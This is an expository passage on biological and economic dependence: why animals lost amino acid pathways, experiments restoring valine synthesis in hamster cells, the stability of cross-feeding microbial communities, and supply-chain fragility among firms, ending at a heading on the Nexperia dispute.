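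The match is not always close. The parasite *Leishmania* and its relatives need nine amino acids, according to *Genome of Ca. Pandoraea novymonadis, an Endosymbiotic Bacterium*, but only six are on the animal list. Two random sets of nine from the 20 amino acids would share six or more about 9% of the time, so this overlap could easily be chance.

Lineages that have lost many pathways usually feed on other organisms or live inside them. *Comparative Genomics of a Bacterivorous Green Alga Reveals Evolutionary Causalities and Consequences* identifies genes that are scarce in animals and other organisms that must swallow their food. The ten gene categories that stood out most all concerned amino acid synthesis, and genes for making vitamins and sterols were also scarce. The same change appears within a single group of algae, the chrysophytes. *Evolution of heterotrophy in chrysophytes as reflected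 by comparative transcriptomics* reports that those that have largely replaced photosynthesis with feeding lack some amino acid pathways or do not use them.

However, organisms that can get nutrients from food do not always lose the ability to make them. Choanoflagellates eat bacteria but have kept most of their pathways. Diplonemids, which are single-celled marine organisms, can get amino acids from food but still have the genes to make all 20, according to *Evolution of metabolic capabilities and molecular features of diplonemids, kinetoplastids, and euglenids*.

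### What an amino acid costs

Of the 20 amino acids, the nine essential ones are mostly those that take the most energy to make. Kasalo, Domazet-Lošo and Domazet-Lošo noticed this pattern and describe their resulting 2026 analysis of animals in the essay *Why animals (and predatory bacteria) outsource costly amino acids*. They propose that natural selection favoured animals that stopped making the amino acids that required the most energy.

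Kasalo, Domazet-Lošo and Domazet-Lošo (2025), in *Bacterial Amino Acid Auxotrophies Enable Energetically Costlier Proteomes*, measure the opportunity cost of making an amino acid. This is the energy the cell uses to make it plus the energy the cell would have gained by burning the starting materials instead. Much of this energy is held in carrier molecules such as NADH, and the amount of ATP they yield depends on how the cell gets its energy. The researchers count each NADH as two ATP in a cell with fully efficient respiration, one in a cell with less efficient respiration, and none in a cell that lives by fermentation.

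Suppose that making an amino acid uses 2 ATP and 3 carriers, and that burning its starting materials would have yielded 1 ATP and 5 carriers. A cell that makes the amino acid instead of burning the materials ends up with 3 fewer ATP and 8 fewer carriers. With efficient respiration, each carrier yields 2 ATP, so the total loss is 19 ATP. With fermentation, the carriers yield no ATP, so the loss is only 3. For a simpler amino acid that uses one carrier, and whose starting materials would have yielded 1 ATP and one carrier, the loss is 5 ATP with efficient respiration and 1 with fermentation. The two amino acids therefore differ by 14 ATP with respiration but only 2 with fermentation, so any selection to save energy should be strongest in organisms that respire, as animals do.

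This measure is better for ranking amino acids than for estimating what an animal saved. Animals can also burn the amino acids they eat, so an animal that builds one into protein gives up the energy it would have got from burning it. As with vitamin C, an animal could also have made much of the saving by making the pathway less active, without losing it.

### Testing the pattern against chance

To test whether the lost amino acids take more energy to make merely by chance, the team compared the real set with every other set of the same size. Suppose there were only five amino acids, which took 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of energy to make, and an organism had lost the two that took the most. Only one of the ten possible pairs has an average that high, so the probability of such a result by chance is 10%. For nine amino acids out of 20, there are 167,960 possible sets. The team reports strong evidence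 from this test that saving energy shaped the losses in animals.

Pickard objects that if animals stopped making certain amino acids only because those take many resources to make and tend to repel water, they should also have lost the ability to make tyrosine, cysteine and alanine. Tyrosine and cysteine are weak counterexamples because animals still rely on essential amino acids for both. They make tyrosine from phenylalanine in a single step, and cysteine with sulphur from methionine. Alanine repels water but takes few resources to make, as cells make it directly from pyruvate, a product of breaking down sugar.

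A more serious problem is that the test treats every set of lost amino acids as equally likely in the absence of selection. Isoleucine, leucine and valine share enzymes, and so do phenylalanine and tryptophan. One broken gene can therefore stop an animal from making several energy-intensive amino acids, so an energy-intensive set is more likely to arise by chance than the test allows for. Adding more animal genomes does not help much, because nearly all animals inherited the same loss.

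Bacteria that hunt other bacteria are a separate case. Kasalo, Domazet-Lošo and Domazet-Lošo (2025) compared two related groups in *Convergence in Amino Acid Outsourcing Between Animals and Predatory Bacteria*. Bdellovibrionota include species that can live only by attacking prey. Most Myxococcota also hunt, but they can scavenge dead matter or survive starvation as spores.

| | Bdellovibrionota | Myxococcota |
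|---|---|---|
| Species examined | 89 | 203 |
| Average number of amino acids they cannot make | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| Species whose missing set is significantly expensive | 61% | 7% |

The Bdellovibrionota have lost nearly the same pathways as animals, except that they still make lysine. This is better evidence than more animal genomes would be, because these bacteria lost their pathways independently of animals. But the 89 species are related, and many probably inherited the same losses, so they count as far fewer than 89 independent cases.

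Across 980 diverse bacteria, Kasalo and colleagues found a moderate correlation between how much energy it takes to make an amino acid and how often bacteria had lost the ability to make it. They cite an earlier study that found no such correlation, and they could not explain the difference. Bacteria also vary far more than animals in which amino acids they can make. *Taxonomic and environmental distribution of bacterial amino acid auxotrophies* (Ramoneda, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 78% of bacterial taxa can make all 20.

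### Pathways that food made unnecessary

The rival explanation is that food made the pathways unnecessary. Every organism builds its proteins from the same 20 amino acids, so an animal that digests whole cells gets all of them. Erives and Fassler connect the losses to the evolution of an internal gut, which let animals extract nutrients efficiently. Natural selection then stopped preserving the pathways, and mutations destroyed them.

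This could have happened quickly. At the breakage rate assumed above for the vitamin C gene, a useless pathway with five genes would disappear after about 200,000 generations, or less than 17,000 years if a generation lasted a month. Choanoflagellates have kept most of their pathways for hundreds of millions of years, so losing them must sometimes have been harmful, perhaps when bacteria were scarce.

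Neither explanation requires a leaky function, because early animals got amino acids by digesting the organisms that made them. As with vitamin C, nothing stopped the loss from spreading, and eventually no animal had the pathway.

The two explanations, selection and decay, are difficult to tell apart because they make many of the same predictions. Amino acids that take a lot of energy to make tend to have long pathways, and a pathway with ten genes breaks twice as often as one with five. Those that take little energy are often only a step or two from the cell's central chemistry, and the enzymes that make them may have other uses. Mutation alone would therefore tend to remove the pathways that use the most energy first. The contrast between the two groups of predatory bacteria is also consistent with both explanations, since a reliable supply of prey would allow either selection or decay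 to remove pathways.

Kasalo and colleagues found that animals use amino acids that take a lot of energy to make more often in their proteins than choanoflagellates do, and that Bdellovibrionota use them more often than Myxococcota. They suggest that obtaining these amino acids from food reduced the energy needed to use them, which allowed new kinds of protein to evolve. But David Liberles points out in a comment on their essay that animals and predatory bacteria also have smaller effective populations than non-predatory bacteria, so these amino acids could have accumulated in their proteins through genetic drift.

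A more decisive comparison would use pathways that have the same number of genes but require different amounts of energy. Those that require more energy should disappear more often if selection for saving energy removed them, but not if they simply decayed. Researchers could also compare respiring and fermenting organisms that have equally reliable food. In the 980 bacteria, a pathway's energy requirement predicted its loss when Kasalo and colleagues calculated the requirement for respiration, but not clearly when they calculated it for fermentation. They applied both calculations to the same bacteria, so this does not show that respiring bacteria lose energy-intensive pathways more readily.

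The most direct test would be to break one of these pathways in a choanoflagellate and see whether the mutant outgrew its ancestor when bacteria were plentiful. D'Souza and Kost did the equivalent with *E. coli* and found that some losses were an advantage. A similar result in choanoflagellates would make the energy explanation much more plausible for animals, although it could not show what happened in animals' ancestors. The evidence shows that animals lost the ability to make a set of amino acids that takes a lot of energy to produce, but it doesn't establish that this energy use was the reason for the loss.

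### Restoring valine in hamster cells

Trolle and colleagues tried to reverse part of this loss in Chinese hamster ovary cells, which grow well in the laboratory. They inserted six *E. coli* genes to test whether the cells could make methionine, threonine, isoleucine and valine, the four amino acids that needed the fewest new genes.

Only valine synthesis worked. It needed four of the six genes, which provide the enzymes for three steps starting from pyruvate. The hamster's own enzymes could do the last step, because animals still use them to break valine down. Cells given only those four genes also grew without valine.

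In a medium without valine, the number of altered cells rose by 32% in six days, while the number of unaltered cells fell by 88%. At that rate, the altered cells would take about 15 days to double in number. To confirm that they were making valine, the team fed them glucose and pyruvate containing a heavy form of carbon. This carbon appeared in only 32% of the valine, compared with 86% of the alanine, which hamster cells normally make for themselves.

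Growth also slowed when the team kept replacing the medium, probably because this removed valine that the cells had released. A mixture of half fresh medium and half medium in which altered cells had already grown kept the cells alive for 49 days, but their average doubling time lengthened from about 5 days in the first half of the experiment to 21 days in the second.

A precursor of valine was building up inside the cells, which suggested that the next enzyme was too slow, so the team added more copies of its gene. In fresh medium without valine, these cells doubled every 3.2 days for 39 days and seemed able to continue indefinitely. Cells without the extra copies doubled every 4.3 days and began to die after 19 days. The medium also contained added pyruvate, and it had less isoleucine than usual because isoleucine inhibits the first of the bacterial enzymes. That inhibition may also explain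 why the cells could not make enough isoleucine, although the same four genes should have been sufficient.

When valine was plentiful, the altered cells grew as well as unaltered ones even though they still made a little valine, so making it was evidently not a large burden. But the experiment was not designed to detect a difference in growth of a fraction of a percent, which could matter greatly over thousands of generations.

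### What reversal requires

The hamster cells show that animal cells can still run a pathway that animals lost more than half a billion years ago. They also show why evolution is unlikely to rebuild one. An alga can regain its METE gene within days when a piece of inserted DNA jumps out, but an animal needs several new genes to make valine, and most of them are of little use without the others. The cell must also produce the enzymes in suitable proportions and regulate them to suit its diet. Restoring the ability to make all nine amino acids would take more than 40 genes, according to Trolle and colleagues, and in a whole animal the pathways would also have to work in the right tissues.

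Other genes may have disappeared as a result of the first losses. Animals lack two chaperones, Hsp78 and Hsp104, which help to rescue proteins that have clumped together after heat damage. In yeast, both attach to two enzymes for making lysine that animals have also lost, but to none of the other lost proteins that Erives and Fassler identified. The researchers suggest that animals could do without the chaperones once the lysine enzymes had gone, though the evidence is indirect. If they are right, restoring the yeast pathway in an animal might require restoring the chaperones too, but engineers could avoid this by using a bacterial pathway instead.

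The easiest way for an organism to recover a lost pathway is to acquire it from another that still has it. Richter and colleagues note that cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and corals, regained the shikimate pathway, which is used to make phenylalanine and tryptophan, by taking up genes from bacteria. Other animals have acquired whole bacteria. The sharpshooter, an insect that lives on nutrient-poor plant sap, houses one bacterium that makes vitamins and another that apparently makes most or all of the insect's essential amino acids, according to research described by the Eisen Lab.

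## What happens to cross-feeding microbes when a partner is lost

In some microbial communities, every member needs a nutrient that another member releases, so losing one can starve all the others. By contrast, an animal that cannot make valine depends on the organisms it eats, but they don't depend on the animal. Biologists have built mutually dependent communities in the laboratory to find out how they fail and whether they can recover.

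### Two yeasts that feed each other

Shou, Ram and Vilar (2007), in *Synthetic cooperation in engineered yeast populations*, altered two strains of yeast so that neither could live alone. One could not make adenine, and the other could not make the amino acid lysine. The team first mixed the two in a medium that contained neither nutrient. Both strains grew briefly on what they had stored and then died, because each made the nutrient the other lacked but released too little of it.

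The team then gave each strain another mutation. A cell normally slows a pathway when its end product builds up. These mutations removed that feedback, so one strain overproduced lysine and the other overproduced adenine. The new pair could grow into a dense culture.

Even these strains released their surplus only when they were close to death. The adenine supplier began to die after about 10 hours without lysine. The lysine supplier survived about 70 hours without adenine before it began to die and release lysine, and by then most of the adenine suppliers were dead.

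For the pair to grow, dying cells must release enough nutrients to more than replace themselves. Suppose one dying adenine supplier releases enough for 4 new lysine suppliers, and each of those eventually releases enough for 5 new adenine suppliers. One death can then lead to 20 new cells of the same strain. The product of the two numbers must be greater than 1, and Shou and colleagues estimated it at about 22 from their measurements. The pair therefore released more than enough in total, but it could still die out if the cells were too sparse.

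### The critical density

A cell takes up a nutrient more slowly when the nutrient is more dilute. At low concentrations, the strain that needs lysine grows at the rate

g = V × L / (K × q)

L is the concentration of lysine, V is the fastest rate at which a cell can take it up, K is the concentration that gives half that rate, and q is the amount of lysine in one new cell. If there are N lysine suppliers per millilitre and each releases an amount s when it dies, L can rise to N × s. The strain that needs lysine increases only if g is greater than its death rate, D, which requires

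N > D × K × q / (V × s)

The critical density is the lowest density of lysine suppliers at which the pair can survive. If each supplier released half as much lysine, the pair would need twice as many suppliers. From their measurements, Shou and colleagues calculated a critical density of about 60,000 suppliers per millilitre when the suppliers start to die. A culture can begin with fewer, because the suppliers first multiply on their own reserves and on adenine from their dying partners.

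A simplified example shows why both partners decline below this density. Suppose each strain loses 2% of its cells per hour and grows in proportion to its partner's density, by 2% per hour when the partner is at 60,000 cells per millilitre. If both strains are at 120,000, each grows by 4% and gains 2% overall, so each supplies more to the other. If both are at 30,000, each grows by only 1% and shrinks by 1% overall. Each then supplies less to the other, and the decline speeds up until both are gone.

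Cross-feeding microbes can show an Allee effect, in which individuals do worse when their population is sparse. In *Mutualistic cross-feeding in microbial systems generates bistability via an Allee effect*, Vet, Gelens and Gonze (2020) modelled two cross-feeding species and found that either both survive or both die out, depending on their starting numbers. A Black Queen community with some helpers left can recover from a shortage because the helpers can grow without the beneficiaries, whereas neither member of a mutually dependent pair can recover before the other.

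Near the threshold density, survival depends on chance. Shou and colleagues started three identical cultures with 11,000 cells of each strain per millilitre, and two survived and one died. Well above the threshold, the pair tolerated very unequal numbers. All the cultures survived at starting ratios from 1 lysine supplier per 100,000 adenine suppliers to 10,000 lysine suppliers per adenine supplier. At the lowest ratio, a culture started with only about 13 lysine suppliers. In longer experiments, cultures that started at 1,000:1 in either direction settled at ratios between 1:5 and 5:1, because the rarer strain had more food per cell.

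The pair also became better at surviving dilution. The original cultures could recover from a 1,000- to 10,000-fold dilution. After ten rounds of dilution and regrowth, or about 70 generations, the evolved cultures could recover from a dilution about 100 times greater, which left 10 to 100 cells per millilitre. The team did not determine whether the cells had become better at surviving starvation or at feeding their partners.

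### The most sensitive member sets the limit

An antibiotic can disable one partner even in a dense culture. Adamowicz, Flynn and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-feeding modulates antibiotic tolerance in bacterial communities*, tested the effect on a community of three species. *E. coli* ate lactose and released acetate, which gave the other two their carbon. *Salmonella* released the amino acid methionine, which this strain of *E. coli* could not make. *Methylobacterium extorquens* supplied nitrogen by breaking down a compound that the others could not use. The team predicted that an antibiotic would stop the whole community from growing at the dose that stopped its most sensitive member, the "weakest link".

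They grew the community and each species alone at a range of drug doses. For each, they recorded the lowest dose at which no growth appeared within three times as long as growth took to appear without the drug. The table gives the median doses in micrograms per millilitre.

| Antibiotic | *E. coli* alone | *Salmonella* alone | *M. extorquens* alone | Interdependent community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
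| Ampicillin | 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Tetracycline | 2 | 50 | 5 | 4 |

Ampicillin stopped the community from growing at a hundredth of the dose that *M. extorquens* could resist alone. Tetracycline stopped it at about a twelfth of the dose that *Salmonella*, the resistant species in that case, could resist alone. When the medium supplied everything the three species needed, so that they only competed, the most resistant species tolerated about as much antibiotic as it did alone. Dependence on sensitive partners, rather than their presence alone, therefore explained its lower tolerance when the species fed one another.

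Tetracycline stopped the community from growing at 4 micrograms per millilitre, not the predicted 2, probably because the drug breaks down within hours. *E. coli* started growing later in the community than it did alone, because it depended on its partners for methionine and nitrogen, and by then less tetracycline was left. *E. coli* on its own also tolerated a higher starting dose when the team let medium containing the drug stand for 20 hours before adding the bacteria.

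A resistant partner can also protect sensitive ones, as in the earlier experiments with β-lactamase. *M. extorquens* makes this enzyme, and on agar plates, *E. coli* and *Salmonella* grew closer to a disc of ampicillin when *M. extorquens* was with them. But *M. extorquens* still did worse in the community, where the bare area around the disc was 37 millimetres across, compared with 27 when it grew alone.

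The effect is weaker when a species can partly do without its partners. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, grows poorly on mucin, the main component of mucus, unless other bacteria break it down first. Ampicillin at doses up to 25 micrograms per millilitre did not reduce its growth when it was grown alone. When it lived on what the other bacteria released, 5 micrograms per millilitre reduced its numbers by inhibiting those bacteria. Adamowicz and colleagues found that inhibiting them only halved the yield of *P. aeruginosa*, whereas in the community of three species, growth stopped.

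*Weakest-Link Dynamics Predict Apparent Antibiotic Interactions in a Model Cross-Feeding Community* (Adamowicz and Harcombe, 2020) used the weakest-link rule to predict from single-species tests whether two drugs would strengthen or weaken each other's effect in a community. The predictions were correct for every combination but one, in which the drugs weakened each other more than expected.

### Why releasing less can be safer

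The yeast pair survived only after Shou and colleagues made both strains release more, which suggests that a larger supply makes mutual dependence more stable. In *Low initial metabolite production enhances stability in syntrophic bacterial consortia*, Ye, Dunn and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *E. coli*. They grew ten pairs of mutants, with one partner needing lysine and the other arginine, for 27 days, moving them to fresh medium every three days. The medium contained only enough of the two amino acids for about one doubling, and seven pairs died out.

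All ten pairs had the same deleted genes, but each was started from different colonies. At the start, each cell of the strain that needed lysine could feed significantly fewer partner cells in the three surviving pairs than in the pairs that failed. Production then stayed fairly steady in the surviving pairs but fell with every transfer in the failing ones.

Three survivors are too few to support a conclusion, so Ye and colleagues measured production in 100 colonies of each mutant and paired high producers with high producers and low with low. After three days of growth, they diluted the cultures 100-fold. The low producers returned to their earlier density and proportions, but the high producers did not and died out after further transfers.

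The team's main explanation is that surplus nutrients support cells that supply none in return. To test this, they added a mutant that could make neither lysine nor arginine. It declined among low producers, even when it initially outnumbered them ten to one, but persisted or spread among high producers. Abundant amino acids also led producers to make less. When high producers spent a month in medium rich in both amino acids, their production fell by about 25% in one strain and 40% in the other. Low producers showed no significant change.

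In these cultures, a low producer's partners seem to get most of what it releases because they are nearby. When a membrane separated the two strains but let small molecules through, exchange fell sharply. However, the high producers died faster than the low producers, which could also have made their pairs less stable. Ye and colleagues do not know what made some colonies produce more. They found differences in gene activity but no consistent differences in the protein-coding DNA.

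The two experiments are compatible if partnerships are stable only when microbes release enough to keep their partners growing, but not much more. The first yeast pair released too little, so extra release rescued it. The *E. coli* pairs grew better as production rose from a low level, but this benefit levelled off while the surplus available to non-producers kept growing.

More exchange need not be harmful when there are no such non-producers. In *Emergent competition resolves the paradox of stable microbial mutualisms*, Meacock, Amicone and Mitri modelled two bacteria that feed each other amino acids and share one carbon source. When one released more amino acid, the populations grew until carbon was the scarcer resource. They then mainly competed for it, which kept the mixture stable. But the model contained only the two producers, so it could not show whether a mutant that released nothing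 would take over.

### Stronger dependence or none

Partners that survive their first weeks together continue to evolve. *Strengthen or Weaken* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a review of experiments on this evolution, concludes that the partners' dependence can become stronger or weaker and that nobody can yet predict which.

Cross-feeding microbes often become more dependent on each other when nutrients are scarce, because a cell that feeds its partner gets more back. In one experiment in the review, *Salmonella* living on waste from *E. coli* evolved to release about 15 times as much methionine as its ancestor. In another, two *Corynebacterium glutamicum* mutants that each needed an amino acid from the other came to grow 23% faster together. Such gains can make losing a partner more harmful. Some evolved *E. coli* strains grew better than their ancestors with a partner but worse without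 one, even when the researchers supplied the missing amino acid.

Dependence weakens if the surroundings supply the nutrient or if a cell recovers the ability to make it. Luo and colleagues describe two specialist bacterial strains that researchers fed naphthalene and pyruvate in turn. Self-sufficient cells evolved and took over, possibly after acquiring the missing genes from the other strain. In a second case, *E. coli* mutants that needed methionine and isoleucine from each other faced either salt or a toxic chemical. One mutant acquired mutations that bypassed its missing step, and it survived while its partner disappeared. Recovering a function can thus save a dependent organism without preserving the partnership, as with the alga that regained its METE gene.

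The review also reports that *E. coli* and *Salmonella* evolved antibiotic resistance more slowly when they depended on each other than when they grew separately. This follows from the weakest-link rule, since a mutant that tolerates more of the drug gains little while its partner still stops growing at the old dose. In a similar experiment with two *E. coli* mutants, interdependent populations died out or grew less well.

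### Living on reserves

A cell that loses its supplier may keep growing for a while on its reserves. Ryback, Bortfeld-Miller and Vorholt (2022), in *Metabolic adaptation to vitamin auxotrophy by leaf-associated bacteria*, measured how long these reserves last in bacteria from the leaves of wild thale cress. They chose 22 strains that each needed at least one of four vitamins, moved them to medium without it, and diluted the cultures after every two doublings so that other nutrients didn't run short.

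Most strains divided only once or twice more, about as often as *E. coli* mutants do. Several that needed biotin divided four or five times, and one strain of *Chryseobacterium* divided nine times. Nine doublings turn one cell into 512, so the original cell must have held about 512 times as much biotin as one of its last descendants needed.

Cells can stretch vitamins this far because they turn them into coenzymes, which help enzymes work but are not used up in the reactions, so growth only dilutes them. Amino acids are harder to stretch because every new cell has to build them into its proteins. The yeast that needed lysine doubled only once or twice on its reserves.

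Dead cells can extend the supply, as they did in the yeast cultures, but at least one cell that needed lysine had to survive until the lysine suppliers began to die. Shou and colleagues calculated that a small culture would need to start with about nine cells that needed lysine, even if it were full of lysine suppliers. Dead cells release their contents only once, so, like reserves, they give a missing partner time to recover, but the remaining cells still starve if it never does.

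### Several suppliers

A community is safer if more than one species supplies each nutrient. If each supplier has an independent 10% chance of disappearing, a nutrient with one supplier has a 10% chance of running out, while one with three has a 0.1% chance. The risk is higher if a single antibiotic can kill all three, because their chances of disappearing are then not independent. Gene loss driven by selection also tends to erode this protection, because it turns suppliers into consumers and so reduces the spare supply.

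Clegg and Gross (2025), in *Cross-feeding creates tipping points in microbiome diversity*, modelled how losses spread through a large community. A species in their model persists only if every substance it needs is present, and a substance is present if at least one of its producers is. When the links between species and substances are random, the share of species that persists, c, satisfies

c = exp(−n × exp(−p × c))

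Here n is the average number of substances a species needs, and p is the average number of species that can produce each substance. The inner term, exp(−p × c), is the chance that a substance has no surviving producer. If a species needs three substances on average, about 93% of species persist when each substance has an average of four possible producers, but about 8% persist when the average is two.

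With four producers, the community can also collapse abruptly. The share of surviving species falls gradually as the average number of needs rises, reaching about 70% at 5.9 needs. Slightly above that, each extinction removes substances that other species need, and the losses continue until fewer than 1% remain. Lowering the average back to 5.9 does not restore the community, because most of the producers are gone. It recovers only when the average falls to about 3.4.

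Clegg and Gross suggest that such collapses help explain why laboratory cultures capture so little of the diversity in nature. A small sample leaves out many producers, so the medium has to supply what they made. In the model, supplying a nutrient has the same effect as reducing the number of nutrients the microbes need, but restoring a collapsed community takes more added nutrients than keeping it intact would have.

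The model probably exaggerates how well spare producers protect a community. It counts a substance as present even if only a few cells make it, but the yeast experiments show that a partner can be present and still be too sparse to supply enough of it. The model also leaves out competition for food, so a spare producer never displaces another.

The pattern of cross-feeding that best supports coexistence depends on how many species a disturbance affects. *The network structure of cross-feeding impacts microbial community diversity under growth-inhibiting stresses* reports that when an inhibitor targeted only some species in a community of three, more species coexisted if they fed one another in a ring. When it targeted all three, coexistence was greatest if every species fed every other. In communities of more than six species, a ring could harm coexistence more than it helped.

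### When mutual dependence makes a community more robust

Mutual dependence can also protect a community from changes that would otherwise let one species take over. In *Species Interactions Differ in Their Genetic Robustness*, Chubiz, Granger and colleagues (2015) used computer models of the metabolism of *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. They disabled every reaction in *E. coli*, one at a time, both in a medium where the two species needed each other and in one where they competed. Fewer of these changes had a substantial effect when the species needed each other.

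The team had expected the two species' need for each other to keep their proportions steady. If a mutation slows *E. coli*, *Salmonella* gets less food and slows down too, whereas a competitor would spread. The yeast strains returned to similar proportions for much the same reason. But when Chubiz and colleagues disabled reactions in *Salmonella* instead, the community was more robust if the species competed than if they needed each other. So even within one pair, the benefit of mutual need depends on which species changes.

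The distance that nutrients spread also affects cross-feeding. Germerodt, Bohl and colleagues (2016), in *Pervasive Selection for Cooperative Cross-Feeding in Bacterial Communities*, simulated *E. coli* strains on a grid, including some that exchanged amino acids and some that only consumed them. When amino acids spread only a short way, the exchanging strains formed clusters, and the consumers survived only around the edges. This clustering allowed more types of bacteria to coexist. In a well-mixed environment, the clusters disappeared and the exchanging strains lost their protection from the consumers.

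Mutual dependence tends to make a community robust when all the partners survive at adequate density and a disturbance mainly changes their proportions. It makes the community fragile when a disturbance stops a partner that nothing else can replace, or dilutes all the partners below the density they need to survive. How much partners depend on each other can also change with their food supply. *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism* reports that two strains that could not live apart in a poor medium became competitors when given enough nutrients. Losing its partner would kill a strain in the poor medium but leave it more food in the richer one.

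## Firms that buy what they used to make

Firms also give up functions that others will perform for them. A carmaker may stop making its own door locks and start buying them, and after some years it no longer has the machines or staff to resume making them. Unlike a microbe, it pays its suppliers and signs contracts with them, and its managers can plan for a shortage.

### Make or buy

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms make anything themselves when they could buy it all on the market. He answered that using the market is itself costly, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. A long-term contract avoids some of this work, but the buyer cannot know years ahead exactly what it will need. Inside a firm, a manager can decide such details later and tell employees what to do.

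Managing also becomes harder as a firm grows, and managers make more mistakes. A firm therefore expands until organising one more activity in-house would cost as much as buying the result on the market or leaving the work to another firm.

Suppose a carmaker makes locks for $10 each. A specialist that supplies five carmakers can make them for $7 and sell them at that price, because it spreads the cost of its machinery over more locks. If negotiating and checking quality add $1 per lock, buying saves the carmaker $2. If they add $4, the carmaker does better to keep making its own. A microbe that drops a gene saves all the resources it used for the gene's work, because it gives its neighbours nothing in return for doing that work. A firm has to pay its supplier, so it saves only the difference between making and buying, which often exists because specialists do the work more cheaply.

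*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence from Japan of such gains. After a high-speed rail line opened, firms found new suppliers and customers, and their performance improved significantly.

### Dependence on a sole supplier

Buying becomes riskier when the buyer or the supplier has invested in something worth much less in any other use. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, calls this asset specificity. The lock supplier may have built a mould that fits only one carmaker's design, and the carmaker may have shaped its doors around that lock. Many suppliers can bid for the first contract, but at renewal only one has the mould and the experience.

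Suppose the carmaker buys a million locks a year, and switching suppliers would cost it $3 million in new tools and delays. The supplier could demand almost $3 more per lock for the next year before the carmaker would gain by leaving. But if nobody else can use the supplier's mould, the carmaker can press for a price that barely covers materials and wages. Each side has leverage, the ability to get something by credibly threatening to withhold what another needs.

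Williamson thinks most people do what they say most of the time. The danger comes when something happens that the contract did not provide for and one side could gain a great deal by abandoning the spirit of the deal. He expects firms to buy standard goods on the market, add safeguards to their contracts as mutual dependence grows, and do the work themselves when dependence and uncertainty are both high. By 2006 economists had run more than 800 tests of this theory, and the reviews he cites found broad support for it. A firm can also redesign its product to use more standard parts, though the product may then perform less well.

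Making everything in-house also has weaknesses. A division that cannot keep its own profits has less reason to save money, and employees can withhold their work just as suppliers can withhold parts. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) describes how strikes at two General Motors parts plants in 1998 shut down 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants. The company's earnings fell by $2.83 billion.

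### A supply network that fails all at once

Having a second supplier for each part seems an obvious protection. Elliott and colleagues modelled how well it works when the suppliers need suppliers of their own. In a very long supply chain, the share of firms able to produce, r, satisfies

r = (1 − (1 − x × r)^n)^m

Each product needs m specially made inputs, and each input has n possible suppliers. A supplier delivers only if it can produce, which has probability r, and its link to the firm works, which has probability x. Each supplier therefore delivers with probability x × r, and all n suppliers of one input fail with probability (1 − x × r)^n. The firm needs at least one supplier to deliver each of its m inputs.

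In one example, each firm needs two inputs, each input has two suppliers, and each supply link works 90% of the time. If 97% of firms can produce, a given supplier delivers with probability 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.87. Both suppliers of an input fail with probability 0.13², or about 0.017, so the firm gets that input with probability 0.983. It gets both inputs with probability 0.983², or about 97%, so the share of firms that can produce can stay at 97%.

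At x = 0.8 it cannot. Firms at the start of the chain use only generic materials, so they can always produce. Of the firms that buy from them, 92% can produce. The share falls to 87% in the next tier, then 82%, and by 14 tiers along it is about 1%.

| Probability that a link works (x) | Firms able to produce, with fixed suppliers | Firms able to produce, buying from any working firm |
|---|---|---|
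| 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 98% |
| 0.85 | 86% | 96% |
| 0.84 | 0% | 95% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 92% |

At the tipping point, x = 27/32 (about 0.844), 79% of firms can still produce, but with slightly weaker links none can. This sudden drop depends on firms having fixed suppliers. If they could turn to any working supplier, as in the last column, weaker links would reduce production only gradually.

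The sudden drop also requires more than one specially made input. With a single input and two suppliers, production declines smoothly to zero as x falls to 0.5. With two inputs, adding a third supplier for each lowers the tipping point to about 0.65 but does not remove it. Clegg and Gross found a similar collapse in their model of microbial communities, where each species also needs several substances at once.

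Short supply chains are safer than the formula implies. Among firms three tiers from generic materials, lowering x from 0.85 to 0.80 reduces the share that are working only from 91% to 82%.

### Why firms stay close to the edge

Firms in the model choose how much to spend on making their links reliable, for example by visiting suppliers or improving contracts. A firm weighs this spending against its own profit and ignores the benefit to its customers and their customers. When its suppliers are already dependable, it has little reason to spend more. Competition also discourages spending, since each firm earns less when more of its rivals can produce.

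Links therefore weaken, but near the tipping point a tiny further weakening leaves many fewer firms able to produce. Those that remain earn more, and a reliable link is worth more to them because their suppliers fail more often, so they spend just enough to stop links from weakening further. Elliott and colleagues proved that, for a whole range of costs, the network settles almost exactly at the tipping point. Their proof covers products with three or more inputs, and their calculations suggest the same for two. A planner who counted everyone's gains would never choose that point, because a little more spending there would greatly increase output.

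Such a network copes well with fires and strikes that break individual links at random. But it fails when a shock such as a credit squeeze, an epidemic or a backlog in the commercial courts slightly weakens all the links at once, before firms have time to strengthen them.

Firms in the model use up their safety margin much as gene loss uses up spare supply, but the model does not measure how much of that margin any real economy has left.

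### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami devastated the north-east coast of Japan and caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output. Carvalho and colleagues used records of who traded with whom, covering about 750,000 firms, to find out how far the damage spread. They compared firms linked to the disaster area with firms further away in the trading network.

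| Link to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth in the following year (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8 |
| Suppliers | 3.1 |
| Customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

The damage spread to customers, who lost parts, and to suppliers, who lost buyers. Using a model of the whole economy, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points over the next year. Without trading links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction would have been 0.21 points, so the links accounted for more than half of it. The total reduction was large for an economy that had grown by an average of 0.6% a year over the previous decade.

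The harm faded with each step away from the coast, and the network did not collapse. This is consistent with Elliott and colleagues, because the collapse they describe results from a slight weakening everywhere, while the earthquake hit one region very hard. National industrial output fell 13.4% in April 2011, but a year after the earthquake it was growing at its earlier rate.

### The Nexperia dispute

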